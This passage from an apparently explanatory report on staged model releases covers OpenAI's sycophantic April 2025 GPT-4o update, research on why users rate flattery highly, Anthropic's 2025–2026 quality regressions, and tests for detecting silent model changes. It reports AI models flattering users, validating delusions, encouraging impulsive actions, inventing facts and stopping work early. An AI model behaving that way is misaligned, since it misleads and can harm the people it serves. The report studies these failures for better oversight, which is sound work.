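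The extra requests may cost little, but someone has to collect the test letters, check the answers and adapt the prompt to the new model. Customers who reserve computing capacity have to plan a separate changeover. Nagvekar also warns that the old and new versions may not be available in the same region. If the insurer has to run them in different regions, the regions rather than the models may cause a difference in response time.

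### When the old version is retired

Pinning only delays an update, because providers eventually shut old versions down. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice in *Model deprecations*. On 30 September 2026, it announced that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November. An insurer that began its four-week canary a month after the announcement would have had only about three days left to fix any problems it found.

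OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models, at least three months for specialised ones and as little as two weeks for previews. But it lists GPT-4.1 with only three months' notice, from 14 October 2026 to 14 January 2027. It also scheduled its hosted evaluation tool to close on 30 November 2026, so customers who had built their tests there had to move them too.

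The replacement model may not accept the same requests. Many customers set a "temperature", which controls how much a model's answers vary. GPT-6 Astra does not support custom temperatures, and the newest version of Anthropic's API rejects the setting altogether. A customer who relied on a low temperature for consistent answers has to find another way to get them.

If customers take no action before a model is retired, the result depends on the provider and their settings. Requests to a retired Claude model fail. Microsoft lets customers choose whether their software stops working on the retirement date or switches automatically to a newer version. An automatic switch keeps the service running but may change its answers without anyone noticing, whereas a failure is obvious.

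After a model version is retired, customers can no longer roll back to it or use it as a control group. They can still make some comparisons using its saved answers, but only on old requests. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its retired models and hopes to make them available again at some point, but for now customers can't use them as a fallback.

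## Harm without an error code: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

A company can release a harmful update to everyone if nothing it measures reflects the harm, even if it chooses a representative first group, waits long enough at each step and keeps the old version ready. This happened to OpenAI in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and encouraged their bad ideas. The small test before the release had gone well because the users in it liked the new version.

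### What counts as semantic harm

An output causes semantic harm if the system delivers it successfully, so no monitor records an error, but its content or what people do as a result leaves someone worse off. In a staged release, "worse off" means compared with the old version's answer. The output does not have to be false, since a true but one-sided answer can also do harm, and not all false answers are harmful.

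When a new version does semantic harm, a metric can respond in three ways:

- **The signal is absent.** The metric does not change.
- **The signal is ambiguous.** The metric changes, but harmless differences between the versions would change it too.
- **The signal is inverted.** The harmful version scores better than the old one.

Suppose a parent asks how much medicine to give a child, and the new version clearly and confidently recommends ten times the right dose. The server records a success, and the parent has no reason to complain. If the child falls ill, the company probably won't hear about it, though a hospital will. Monitoring shows no fault, as with Tesla's rolling stops, which nobody had defined as one.

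Now suppose a nurse asks about the same medicine and the model replies that it can't help. To the nurse this looks like an error, but the server again records a success. The refusal is semantic harm if she needed the answer and the old version would have given it. A company can count refusals, and a randomly chosen control group can rule out the possibility that the count rose because users started asking different questions. But neither shows whether the new version is turning away nurses or people who mean to poison someone. If a separate filter had blocked the question and returned an error code, ordinary monitoring could have counted it, and the case would fall outside the definition of semantic harm.

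A biased summary can mislead without containing a false sentence. If a councillor asks a model to summarise public comments on a new road and it leaves out most of the objections, the councillor can't see what is missing. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) distinguishes this fault, in which the model biases which evidence people see, from hallucination. In its experiment, people tried to work out a hidden rule behind sequences of numbers. Those who worked with an ordinary GPT model became an average of 5.4 points more confident between the first and third rounds. Random examples that fitted the true rule would have shown them numbers they did not expect.

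Flattery can make a harmful answer look like a good one in ratings and usage data. A user who is told that a poor business plan is brilliant may give the answer a thumbs-up, come back the next day and invest their savings in the plan.

The same fault can fall under all three headings, depending on the metric. Flattery leaves error codes unchanged. It may make conversations longer, which is ambiguous because useful answers can do that too. It may also raise users' ratings. Engineers therefore have to work out separately how a given harm would affect each metric.

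### How OpenAI trained and chose the new version

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. This was reasonable, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The update also included fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

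A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings give the frank answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. If the ratings have a weight of w and the main signal has the rest, the frank answer scores 0.8 − 0.3w and the flattering one 0.6 + 0.3w. The flattering answer wins when w exceeds one third. Below that point, training still favours the frank answer, so a modest change in the weights can produce a large change in behaviour. OpenAI has not published its actual weights.

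*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, describes how OpenAI chose the version it released. It is based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers made many candidates, kept a handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety, and tried these on some users in A/B tests. According to four employees, users preferred the answers of one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

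The Model Behavior team, which looks after ChatGPT's tone, said that HH felt off. It was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in exaggerated language. OpenAI's release process had no evaluation for sycophancy, so these impressions were the only direct evidence against the update. The company launched it because users had responded well, and later called that decision wrong.

The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts may be accurate if that discussion never made it into the formal test results. If so, the staff who decided on the launch may have heard a vaguer objection than the one the team meant.

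OpenAI had also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users both to help train the model and then to help judge it. A model that has learned to win approval will tend to do well in a test of approval, whether or not its answers have improved. Choosing the most popular of several candidate models makes this worse, because the test tends to select the one that flatters users most.

### From launch to rollback

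| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late March | OpenAI releases the previous version, known internally as GG. |
| Thursday 24 April | The rollout of HH begins. |
| Friday 25 April | The rollout finishes. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announces that GPT-4o has improved in "both intelligence and personality". |
| Saturday and Sunday | Users complain, and staff watch early usage and feedback. By Sunday they conclude that the model is not behaving as it should. |
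| Late on Sunday 27 April | OpenAI changes the system prompt to reduce the flattery quickly. |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI begins a full rollback to GG, which takes about 24 hours. |

Users complained about the update. When one mockingly asked whether a cafe for soggy cereal was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI also found that the model validated doubts, fuelled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The company's first statement after the rollback, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week and that OpenAI had focused too much on short-term feedback.

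The rollback worked technically, but the version it restored was also sycophantic. Altman wrote that the last couple of updates had made the chatbot too flattering and annoying. OpenAI did not want to go back further because the restored version was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier ones. The A/B test had presumably compared the withdrawn update with this already flattering version, so even a good measure of sycophancy would have shown only how much worse the update was than the version before it.

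Nobody knows how much lasting harm HH did in its few days of general use. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, nine of whom went to hospital and three of whom died. These cases extend well beyond the April release, and some began before it, so they can't be attributed to this update alone. They do show the kind of harm that OpenAI's monitoring could miss, because its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence campaigns and child exploitation at the time, but not yet for signs of distress.

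One early warning had come from users whom a satisfaction survey would have counted among the happiest. In March, Altman and other executives received emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them.

### Why more data would not have helped

The case against judging such a release by satisfaction and use is short:

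1. A rollback trigger based on satisfaction or use fires only if one of them falls.
2. Sycophancy raises both.
3. The trigger therefore lets a sycophantic version through, and a larger or longer canary makes this more certain.

The last step is surprising because more data usually improves a decision. Suppose users give a thumbs-up to 70% of the old version's rated answers and 72% of the new version's, and the difference is due entirely to flattery. The company releases whichever version scores higher. With 100 ratings for each version, it releases the harmful one about 62% of the time and avoids doing so only by chance in the other cases. With 1,000 ratings each, it releases the harmful version about 84% of the time, and with 10,000, about 99.9%.

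A sequential test or a stricter limit on false alarms would not change this, because the measurement is accurate and users do like the new version more. Extra data would therefore push the company towards the worse version, whereas if there were no signal, extra data would just not help it choose.

The first premise describes OpenAI's A/B test well but not the whole decision, because staff also knew about the testers' doubts. The second premise is a claim about human behaviour that several research groups have tested.

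### Do people prefer sycophantic answers?

The most direct evidence comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read an answer that either took their side or did not. One also varied how warm and human the answer sounded, and the other varied whether participants believed a person or an AI had written it. In the remaining experiment, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns.

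The table gives the estimated effect of the sycophantic answers, in points on seven-point scales:

| Experiment | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the conflict | Rated quality of the answer | Intention to return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, tone varied (804 people) | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 | +0.83 |
| Imagined dispute, supposed author varied (801 people) | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 | +0.96 |
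| Real conflict, live chat (800 people) | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 | +0.61 |

The harm and the good ratings appeared together in all three experiments. Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute. Of those who had received critical answers, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received sycophantic ones. Users could not easily have reported the problem because they did not notice it. They described the sycophantic chatbot as objective or fair about as often as the other one.

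These experiments probably overstate people's preference for the sycophantic model, because the alternative was unusually harsh. According to an earlier version of the paper, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), the sycophantic model in the live chat had to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, while the other model had to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. The researchers left out a neutral version because participants often took neutral answers as agreement.

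Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, included a neutral chatbot, whose answers a second model edited to remove validating language. In one study, 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without knowing which was which, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. That is well above the third expected by chance, though almost half preferred one of the others. Those who chose the sycophantic chatbot said that it understood them best, but they were no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice.

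The same researchers tested whether the preference wears off, which matters for whether a longer bake time would solve the problem. They randomly assigned 1,364 people to one of the three chatbots or to none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks. Participants consistently rated the sycophantic chatbot more helpful than the neutral one and felt increasingly understood by it. The sycophantic group also became less satisfied with their contact with real people than the neutral group, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70.

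That difference is small, but no metric inside a chatbot would record it. A three-week canary judged by ratings would have favoured the sycophantic version throughout. The study is weaker evidence about use, because participants were paid and received a bonus for completing their sessions. It also can't rule out that people tire of flattery after several months.

### Where the preference stops

More sycophancy does not always bring better ratings. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared a model's normal version with versions instructed to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic. They first challenged each version repeatedly on factual questions. The objective version finished with the right answer 81.9% of the time, the normal one 59.6%, the mildly sycophantic one 44.7% and the strongly sycophantic one 8.7%.

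Two hundred people then each discussed topics such as the four-day week with one of the versions. They rated the objective version 3.76 out of 5 for satisfaction and the normal one 4.41. But the two sycophantic versions did no better than the normal one, and people did not hold longer conversations with them. A second study, in which 198 people wrote emails with the chatbot's advice, detected no difference in the quality of the emails.

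So the second premise needs a correction. Making an already agreeable model more agreeable may leave its ratings unchanged instead of raising them. Even so, a company that tested each version against the normal one and rolled back whenever satisfaction fell would release the strongly sycophantic version, which gave up almost every correct answer under pressure, and reject the objective one.

The study had about 50 people per version, so it could have missed small differences between the normal and sycophantic versions. The researchers also measured accuracy and satisfaction in separate tasks. They can't say whether people disliked the objective version's disagreement or only the way it disagreed. If the problem was the way it disagreed, a company could perhaps make a model that is both frank and popular.

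The type of sycophancy matters as well. Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, asked people to read conversations between a user and a chatbot and to rate the chatbot. The ratings separated into three traits:

- **Obsequiousness**, meaning excessive flattery and eagerness to please, went with lower trust (correlations of −0.26 and −0.34 in two samples) and less wish to use the chatbot (−0.18 and −0.23).
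- **Excitement** about the conversation went with higher trust (0.24 and 0.25) and more wish to use it (0.29 and 0.32).
- **Uncritical agreement** had almost no relation to either.

This may explain why HH did well in the A/B test but was mocked in public. Participants in this research read someone else's conversation, and most people who laughed at the soggy cereal cafe saw another user's screenshot, and flattery seems ridiculous when it is meant for someone else. The correlations also suggest that the public is good at noticing gushing praise but poor at noticing quiet agreement with a bad decision, which can do more harm.

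### Evidence from real conversations

Experiments with paid participants may not reflect ordinary use. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used software to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for ones that might lead users to believe false things, hand over their moral judgments or act against their own values. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of this received a thumbs-up more often than average.

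This fits the argument but does not prove that the risky answers caused the good ratings. People who discuss their private lives with a chatbot may rate it more generously than people who want help with a spreadsheet. The researchers also did not know how the same users would have rated a different answer.

They also found about 50 instances in which users had apparently come to believe conspiracy theories or other distorted ideas and acted on them, for example by ending relationships. Most of these users still expressed belief rather than regret. Other users sent messages that Claude had drafted for them and immediately regretted it. Users who still held the distorted beliefs had no reason to complain, so a company might hear only from those who regretted their messages.

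Severe cases would be hard to detect even if everyone affected complained. The most common severe problem, a serious distortion of the user's beliefs, arose in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. If a new version caused such a problem in one conversation in 1,000, and every affected user gave a thumbs-down instead of a thumbs-up, the approval rate would fall by 0.1 percentage points. If the rate started at 70%, a standard test would need more than three million ratings per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop.

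The research supports the claim that people rate agreement more highly than frank criticism, but the evidence that sycophancy increases use is weaker. Most of the experiments asked people what they intended to do, and Naveed and Fain found no difference in conversation length. The best evidence on actual behaviour is what four employees told the Times about HH, and OpenAI has never published the figures.

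### Live use did reveal the problem

A defender of staged release can point out that real users found the problem with HH within about two days, after offline evaluations had missed it. OpenAI itself wrote that real-world use helps it spot subtle changes in tone or style. On this view, the company's mistake was to finish the rollout in two days, because a slower one would have produced the same complaints from far fewer people.

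This is partly right. If OpenAI had stopped at 5% over that weekend, up to 25 million weekly users would have had the new version instead of 500 million. If nobody had noticed a problem after a week at 5% and OpenAI had then released HH to everyone, total exposure would have been only slightly greater than it was, because a week at 5% adds about as much exposure as a third of a day at 100%.

But a small group might not have produced the same complaints. The A/B test was already a small release, and neither OpenAI nor the Times mentions an outcry from its users. After the full release, people knew from Altman's announcement that something had changed, and they could repeat each other's questions and get similarly absurd answers. In a secret 5% test, most people who tried the soggy cereal question would have reached the old version, and a user who got a strange answer would have had no reason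 to suspect an update. A company that wants complaints from its first group should tell users they have a new version and give them an easy way to report problems, as Tesla did for early-access owners with version 10.3.

GG is a stronger reason for doubt. It was sycophantic too, and hundreds of millions of people had used it for about a month, yet OpenAI withdrew it only to release a worse version, then brought GG back. Live use exposed the version whose flattery was absurd enough to share, but it did not lead OpenAI to withdraw the milder GG, even at full rollout.

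### A missing metric

A better defence of the method is that it worked as intended and OpenAI had left out a metric. The risk of sycophancy was well known. In 2021 a researcher had described models that pursue human approval above all else, in 2022 Anthropic had built an evaluation for sycophancy, and OpenAI's own published principles discouraged it.

Such a metric can come from a small test. 100 questions per version would usually be enough to reveal a gap as large as the one between the objective and normal versions in Naveed and Fain's factual test, and no user would have to see either model. If staff had seen a result like this alongside the ratings, they could have recognised the popularity of HH as a warning.

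This defence is convincing for April 2025, but an offline evaluation would have caught the fault, so the canary would have contributed little. The defence also depends on someone anticipating the harm before the release. OpenAI had listed sycophancy as a bad behaviour but had not built a test for it into its process, and the next fault may be one that nobody has listed.

Engineers would also have to decide how much agreement is too much. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* (2026), Cheng and colleagues accept that no single human baseline is perfect, because people use the same chatbot as an adviser, an editor and an assistant. A canary avoids this difficulty by comparing the new version's sycophancy only with the old version's. But a series of updates could each add a little sycophancy, so the company also needs an absolute limit, as web services do.

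Finally, a bad result on the new metric must be enough to block an update, even if ratings and daily use rise. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which validated users less and resisted delusional thinking better. Some users found it cold. By October, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT had told employees that the safer version was not connecting with users, and an accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. If a company averages a sycophancy score with ratings and daily use, a large gain in popularity can outweigh a bad sycophancy score. Treating sycophancy as a critical metric, as Spinnaker allows for technical faults, would prevent this if the company is willing to reject an update that its users like.

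## Quality loss that looks like ordinary variation

Users liked OpenAI's sycophantic update, but they complained about the faults that Anthropic introduced into Claude in 2025 and 2026. Despite the complaints, Anthropic took weeks to find most of these faults. Every request succeeded, and a language model gives some bad answers even when nothing is wrong, so users could not tell whether a poor answer came from a fault or from chance, and at first Anthropic could not either.

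### Three server faults in August and September 2025

Anthropic runs its Claude models on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in how servers using these chips ran the models.

The routing error began on 5 August. At first it sent 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for a forthcoming version with a much longer context window (the amount of text a model can take into account at once). On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spreads requests over its servers misrouted more of them, and the share peaked at 16% two days later. Misrouted requests got worse answers, though Anthropic did not explain why.

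Some users were affected much more than others, because once a conversation had reached the wrong server, later messages usually went there too. About 30% of Claude Code users in this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. On Amazon's cloud service, misrouting never affected more than 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests.

The corrupted output came from a faulty configuration that Anthropic installed on its TPU servers on 25 August. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, by giving every possible token a probability and picking one. The servers occasionally gave a high probability to a token that made no sense. An answer to an English question might contain a Thai greeting, and code might contain an obvious syntax error. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

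The compiler fault, also on TPUs, affected how the software picked each token. The software considers only the most probable tokens, to avoid producing nonsense. Finding them exactly is slow when a model is spread over dozens of chips, so Anthropic used a faster, approximate method that should have made mistakes only among the least probable tokens. Because of the fault, this method sometimes dropped the most probable token. For example, "Paris" could be excluded when a model was completing "The capital of France is".

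In December 2024, engineers noticed that the most probable token sometimes disappeared, and they added a workaround. They removed it in August 2025 after correcting what they believed was the cause, a mismatch in numerical precision. But the workaround had also been hiding the fault in the approximate method. Whether this fault appeared depended on how many requests a server processed together, and even on whether debugging tools were running. Anthropic never reproduced it on Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there as a precaution. It has since switched to the exact method, which is slightly less efficient.

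### Why the canary group did not reveal them

Before releasing changes widely, Anthropic's engineers ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance checks, tried out the model themselves, and then deployed it to a small canary group, but none of these steps caught the faults in time.

Evaluations can miss a loss of quality partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Suppose a stray character breaks a program that Claude is writing. Claude runs the program, sees the error, fixes the line and passes the test, so the evaluation records a success. A user may encounter the same mistake in a task with no such check, or may just notice that everything takes longer.

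Anthropic's privacy rules also limited when engineers could read conversations, especially ones that users had not submitted as feedback. The rules protect users, but they kept engineers from seeing many of the bad answers needed to reproduce the faults.

Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, and staff did not immediately connect them with that day's routing change. Google Cloud's practice of reversing any recent change that staff can't rule out as the cause would probably have reduced the number of misrouted requests, but it would have left the original error from 5 August in place. Users provided much of the evidence. In *Model output quality* (2025), a log on its status page, Anthropic thanks them for detailed reports that helped to isolate the bugs.

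Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on the live system, where routing errors can occur. Mike Hearn, a commenter quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), thought the company was relying too much on evaluations and seemed to lack ordinary unit tests. His criticism is fair for the compiler fault, because a test could give the approximate method a list of known probabilities and check that the highest one survives, without anyone having to judge the quality of an answer. But the test would have had to cover the batch sizes that triggered the fault.

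### Three changes to Claude Code in March and April 2026

The next year's faults were in the products built around the model, mainly Claude Code. Anthropic said that customers who used the model directly through the API were unaffected.

The lower default reasoning effort was a deliberate trade-off. At high effort, Claude sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, Claude was slightly less intelligent but much faster on most tasks at medium effort, so the company made medium the default on 4 March. After users complained, Anthropic made the setting easier to see, but most people left it at medium. The company restored the old default on 7 April.

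The caching bug began on 26 March. Claude's earlier reasoning normally stays in the conversation, including its reasons for editing a file or running a command. To save users money, Anthropic decided to clear old reasoning once when someone returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of the bug, the program instead cleared it at every later turn. Claude kept working, but with less and less record of the reasons for its actions, and it became repetitive and made odd choices. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

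On 16 April, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited Claude to 25 words between actions and 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal tests had shown no loss of quality. Anthropic later tested the prompt line by line with a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company removed the limit on 20 April.

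The usual canary metrics could have made two of these changes look like improvements, since less reasoning makes responses faster and shorter answers cost less to produce. The caching bug caused cache misses, because each time the program dropped old reasoning, the server could no longer reuse its stored work on the conversation. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits unexpectedly fast. Comparing cache misses between a canary and a control group might have caught the bug, if the canary included enough sessions that people had left idle for an hour.

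Anthropic's staff used Claude Code every day, but many of them had a version for testing new features. An internal experiment with message queues made the caching bug harder to reproduce. A separate change to how the program displayed reasoning happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so staff missed it even when they tested the public version. The faulty code had already passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of test. Anthropic later gave that code to its automated reviewer again. Given all the relevant code, Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 did not.

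### Several changes at once

Anthropic began to investigate complaints in early March, but the faults kept changing:

| Dates in 2026 | Changes later found to reduce quality |
|---|---|
| 4–26 March | Lower default effort |
| 26 March – 7 April | Lower default effort and the caching bug |
| 7–10 April | Caching bug |
| 10–16 April | None of the three |
| 16–20 April | Length limit |

Someone who still had trouble on 8 April could reasonably but wrongly have concluded that the default effort was not to blame, because Anthropic had just restored it. The length limit arrived on the same day as Opus 4.7, so a user who switched to the new model that day could not tell whether the model or the prompt had made the code worse.

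The changes also affected different people. The caching bug occurred only in interrupted sessions, and the lower default did not affect anyone who had chosen their own setting. In 2025, the faults had affected different models on different chips. In both years, the combined complaints looked like a vague, inconsistent decline with no single cause.

A company can separate overlapping changes by assigning each one to users at random, independently of the others. Change B then reaches about half the users with change A and about half of those without it, so it adds noise without biasing the comparison. This works less well when changes interact, and Anthropic says the length limit reduced quality in combination with other prompt changes. To detect an interaction, engineers have to compare groups with both changes, only one, or neither, which takes considerably more data.

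Teams also need to record the exact version, settings and server type behind every answer. Without that record, they can't sort the complaints, however many they have.

### How many answers a comparison needs

Suppose Claude completes 70% of a set of coding tasks and a new version completes 67%. For an 80% chance of detecting this at the 5% significance level, the number of graded tasks needed in each group is roughly:

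16 × 0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 0.03² ≈ 3,700

The 0.7 × 0.3 measures how much results vary from task to task, and 0.03 is the drop. The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², or 15.7, rounded up, where 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen error rates. Because the drop is squared, detecting a one-point drop takes nine times as many tasks as detecting a three-point drop, or about 34,000 per group. An evaluation that gives 500 tasks to each version can reliably detect only a drop of about 8 points.

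A fault that affects only a few requests is hard to detect in an overall average. Suppose 0.8% of requests are misrouted, and those requests succeed 50% of the time instead of 70%. The overall success rate falls by 0.16 percentage points, and detecting that drop would take about 1.3 million tasks per group. If engineers compare the two types of server directly, the difference is 20 points and about 90 tasks per group are enough.

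Offline tests can be more efficient because both versions can attempt the same tasks. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) recommend ignoring the tasks on which the versions agree. Suppose the versions disagree on 100 of 1,000 tasks, and the new one is worse on 65 and better on 35. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this bad would occur by chance only about 0.2% of the time. If each version had attempted a separate set of 1,000 tasks, the same three-point drop would not be significant. If versions typically disagree on 10% of tasks, about 900 shared tasks are enough for the example above.

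Kübler and colleagues used this method to detect a drop of only 0.3%. They also cite research in which harmless rounding differences between computers changed a reasoning model's accuracy by up to 9%, so a single benchmark result can easily mislead.

Comparing versions on live conversations takes more data, partly because each user talks to only one version, so engineers can't pair the answers. There is also usually no known right answer, so a grader has to judge, and it makes mistakes. If the grader is right 80% of the time about both good and bad answers, a true drop in the success rate from 70% to 67% is measured as a drop from 62% to 60.2%. Detecting that 1.8-point difference takes about 11,600 conversations per group.

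Conversations with the same person also tend to resemble each other. If each user contributes ten conversations and the correlation between them is 0.1, the number needed rises by a factor of 1.9, to about 22,000. Anthropic has millions of users and could collect this many quickly. It would be harder to grade them well without violating users' privacy, and to do so separately for each model, chip and product.

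### Detecting a change from outside

Customers can't see the servers, but they can test whether a model's answers have changed. Researchers have made this much cheaper in recent years.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, asked models to continue 25 short extracts from Wikipedia about ten times each. Their test compares a service's answers with those from a trusted copy of the model, position by position. If the answers within each set resemble each other more than they resemble the other set, the service is probably running something else. The researchers tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models and found that 11 differed from the versions Meta had published. One differed about as much as if the provider had substituted another company's model.

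*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends a model only the letter "x" and records the probabilities it gives to possible first tokens. These fluctuate slightly even when nothing has changed, so the test compares averages over several requests. It can detect a single step of further training. The researchers monitored 189 services every hour for just over four months and found 37 suspected changes, none of them in OpenAI's 19 services. Two providers replied to the researchers' questions but would not give details. Only 23% of the services the researchers could reach on one large marketplace return the probabilities this test needs.

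Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, avoid that limitation by looking for prompts on which two first tokens are almost exactly tied. They set the temperature as low as possible to minimize variation, but the model still gives each tied token about half the time. If an update moves the two tokens' scores apart by even 0.02, the odds at a temperature of 0.001 become e²⁰, or almost 500 million to one, and the model almost always gives the same token. At the ordinary temperature of 1, the split would only change from 50–50 to about 50.5–49.5. They found lasting changes in 8 of 53 services over 23 days, and one provider confirmed one of them in its public log.

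In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) instead ask a model to choose a number, letter or colour many times. Models differ in which options they choose most often, so the pattern of choices can identify the model. The test is meant for customers whose reseller may be secretly substituting a cheaper model.

| Method | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing longer texts (Gao and colleagues) | Detected a typical alteration 77.4% of the time, with 5% false alarms | Under $1 per test |
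| Probabilities of the first token (Chauvin and colleagues, 2025) | 0.915 | $0.14 a year, tested hourly |
| Tied first tokens (Chauvin and colleagues, 2026) | 0.9 | $2.20 a year, tested hourly |
| Repeated choices (Miao and colleagues) | High detection rates in 240 model substitutions, at a 5% significance level | $0.003 to $0.048 per test |

The figures 0.915 and 0.9 are the chance that a changed model gets a higher score than an unchanged one; guessing would give 0.5. The text comparison scored 0.670 on the same small changes as the 2025 method and would have cost $146 a year. The researchers counted only jumps of at least 12 standard deviations to avoid false alarms from hourly testing.

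These tests show that something changed, but not what changed or whether the answers got worse. Gao and colleagues found only a moderate link between the size of a difference and the change in accuracy on coding tasks (R² = 0.392). Minor changes in settings can also set off the repeated-choice test. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applies the text comparison to unofficial resellers, notes that a pass covers only the prompts tested.

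These tests would probably have missed most of Anthropic's faults. At a rate of 0.8%, the routing error would have affected about two requests in a test of 250. In 2026, a test of the API would correctly have found no change, because the faults were in Claude Code. A one-letter prompt could not have revealed a bug that began after an hour's break. The tied-token method also needs a very low temperature, which some of the newest models no longer let customers set. Providers could still use such tests internally, for instance to check that different chips produce the same probabilities.

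### What users' own records can and cannot show

The most detailed complaint about Claude Code came from Stella Laurenzo, who directs AI work at the chipmaker AMD. In April 2026 she published an analysis of 6,852 sessions containing 234,760 tool calls (actions such as reading or editing a file). According to Claw Times, the average number of times Claude read files before making an edit fell from 6.6 to 2. A program used to detect Claude stopping early or avoiding responsibility recorded no violations before 8 March, then about ten a day through the end of the month.

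This is much stronger evidence than a general impression that Claude had become lazy, because it measures behaviour over months of similar work and shows changes far too large to be chance. However, the work was unusual. ai-suka (2026) reports that it involved more than 50 simultaneous sessions on a compiler project, so the figures may not apply to someone building a small website.

The audit was less reliable about the cause, which it identified as a change that hid Claude's reasoning from users. According to Paxton's *Claude Code Lost Its Thinking Budget*, this change went from 1.5% to 100% in about a week as the tool's behaviour got worse. But Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, replied that it affected only the display, not the reasoning itself. The audit had relied on transcripts saved on the user's computer, which do not show what happened on Anthropic's side,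 as gu-log's *17,871 Thinking Blocks Later* (2026) explains. Anthropic had also lowered the default effort on 4 March, so the dates alone could not separate the effects of the two changes.

The data had other weaknesses. According to a copy of the analysis posted by benvanik, in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, Claude produced the analysis and had deleted the logs from January. Only a summary remained of that month, which served as the example of good performance.

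More careful logging would not solve the whole problem. *Reading the Claude Code Hidden Problem Analysis* (ice-ice-bear, 2026) describes another audit, which recorded about 17,000 requests between Claude Code and Anthropic's servers but could not capture the tokens used for reasoning. McCanna found that Claude Code's local logs contain an encrypted signature in place of the reasoning, and that the API normally returns only a summary of it.

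Anthropic can see details of a session that the user cannot. After reading five conversations that a user had reported, Cherny, again as bcherny, wrote that the sessions had all requested high effort, but Claude had done no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts. Anthropic's report on the three faults does not list this problem as a cause, so the report may not account for everything users noticed.

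Complaints can also increase when nothing has changed. In 2024, users thought Claude 3 had become worse since its launch. Willison quotes Jason Clinton of Anthropic, who replied that every server was running the same model file and the same software as at launch. He may well have been right, but the faults of 2025 show that quality can decline even when the model file is unchanged. Fortune (2026) reports that some Claude Code users felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's response to their complaints. The company could make such disputes easier to settle by labelling each answer with a code that identifies the software version, settings and type of server. Users could then sort their records by code to see whether the bad answers had something in common.

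## Signals that can stand in for error codes

A label on each answer can identify the version that wrote it, but to judge whether the answer was any good, a company needs a signal that depends on what the answers contain or how people react to them. The main candidates are graders, replayed conversations, summaries of use, and reports from users and expert testers. All of them are more error-prone than a count of failed requests.

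### Graders

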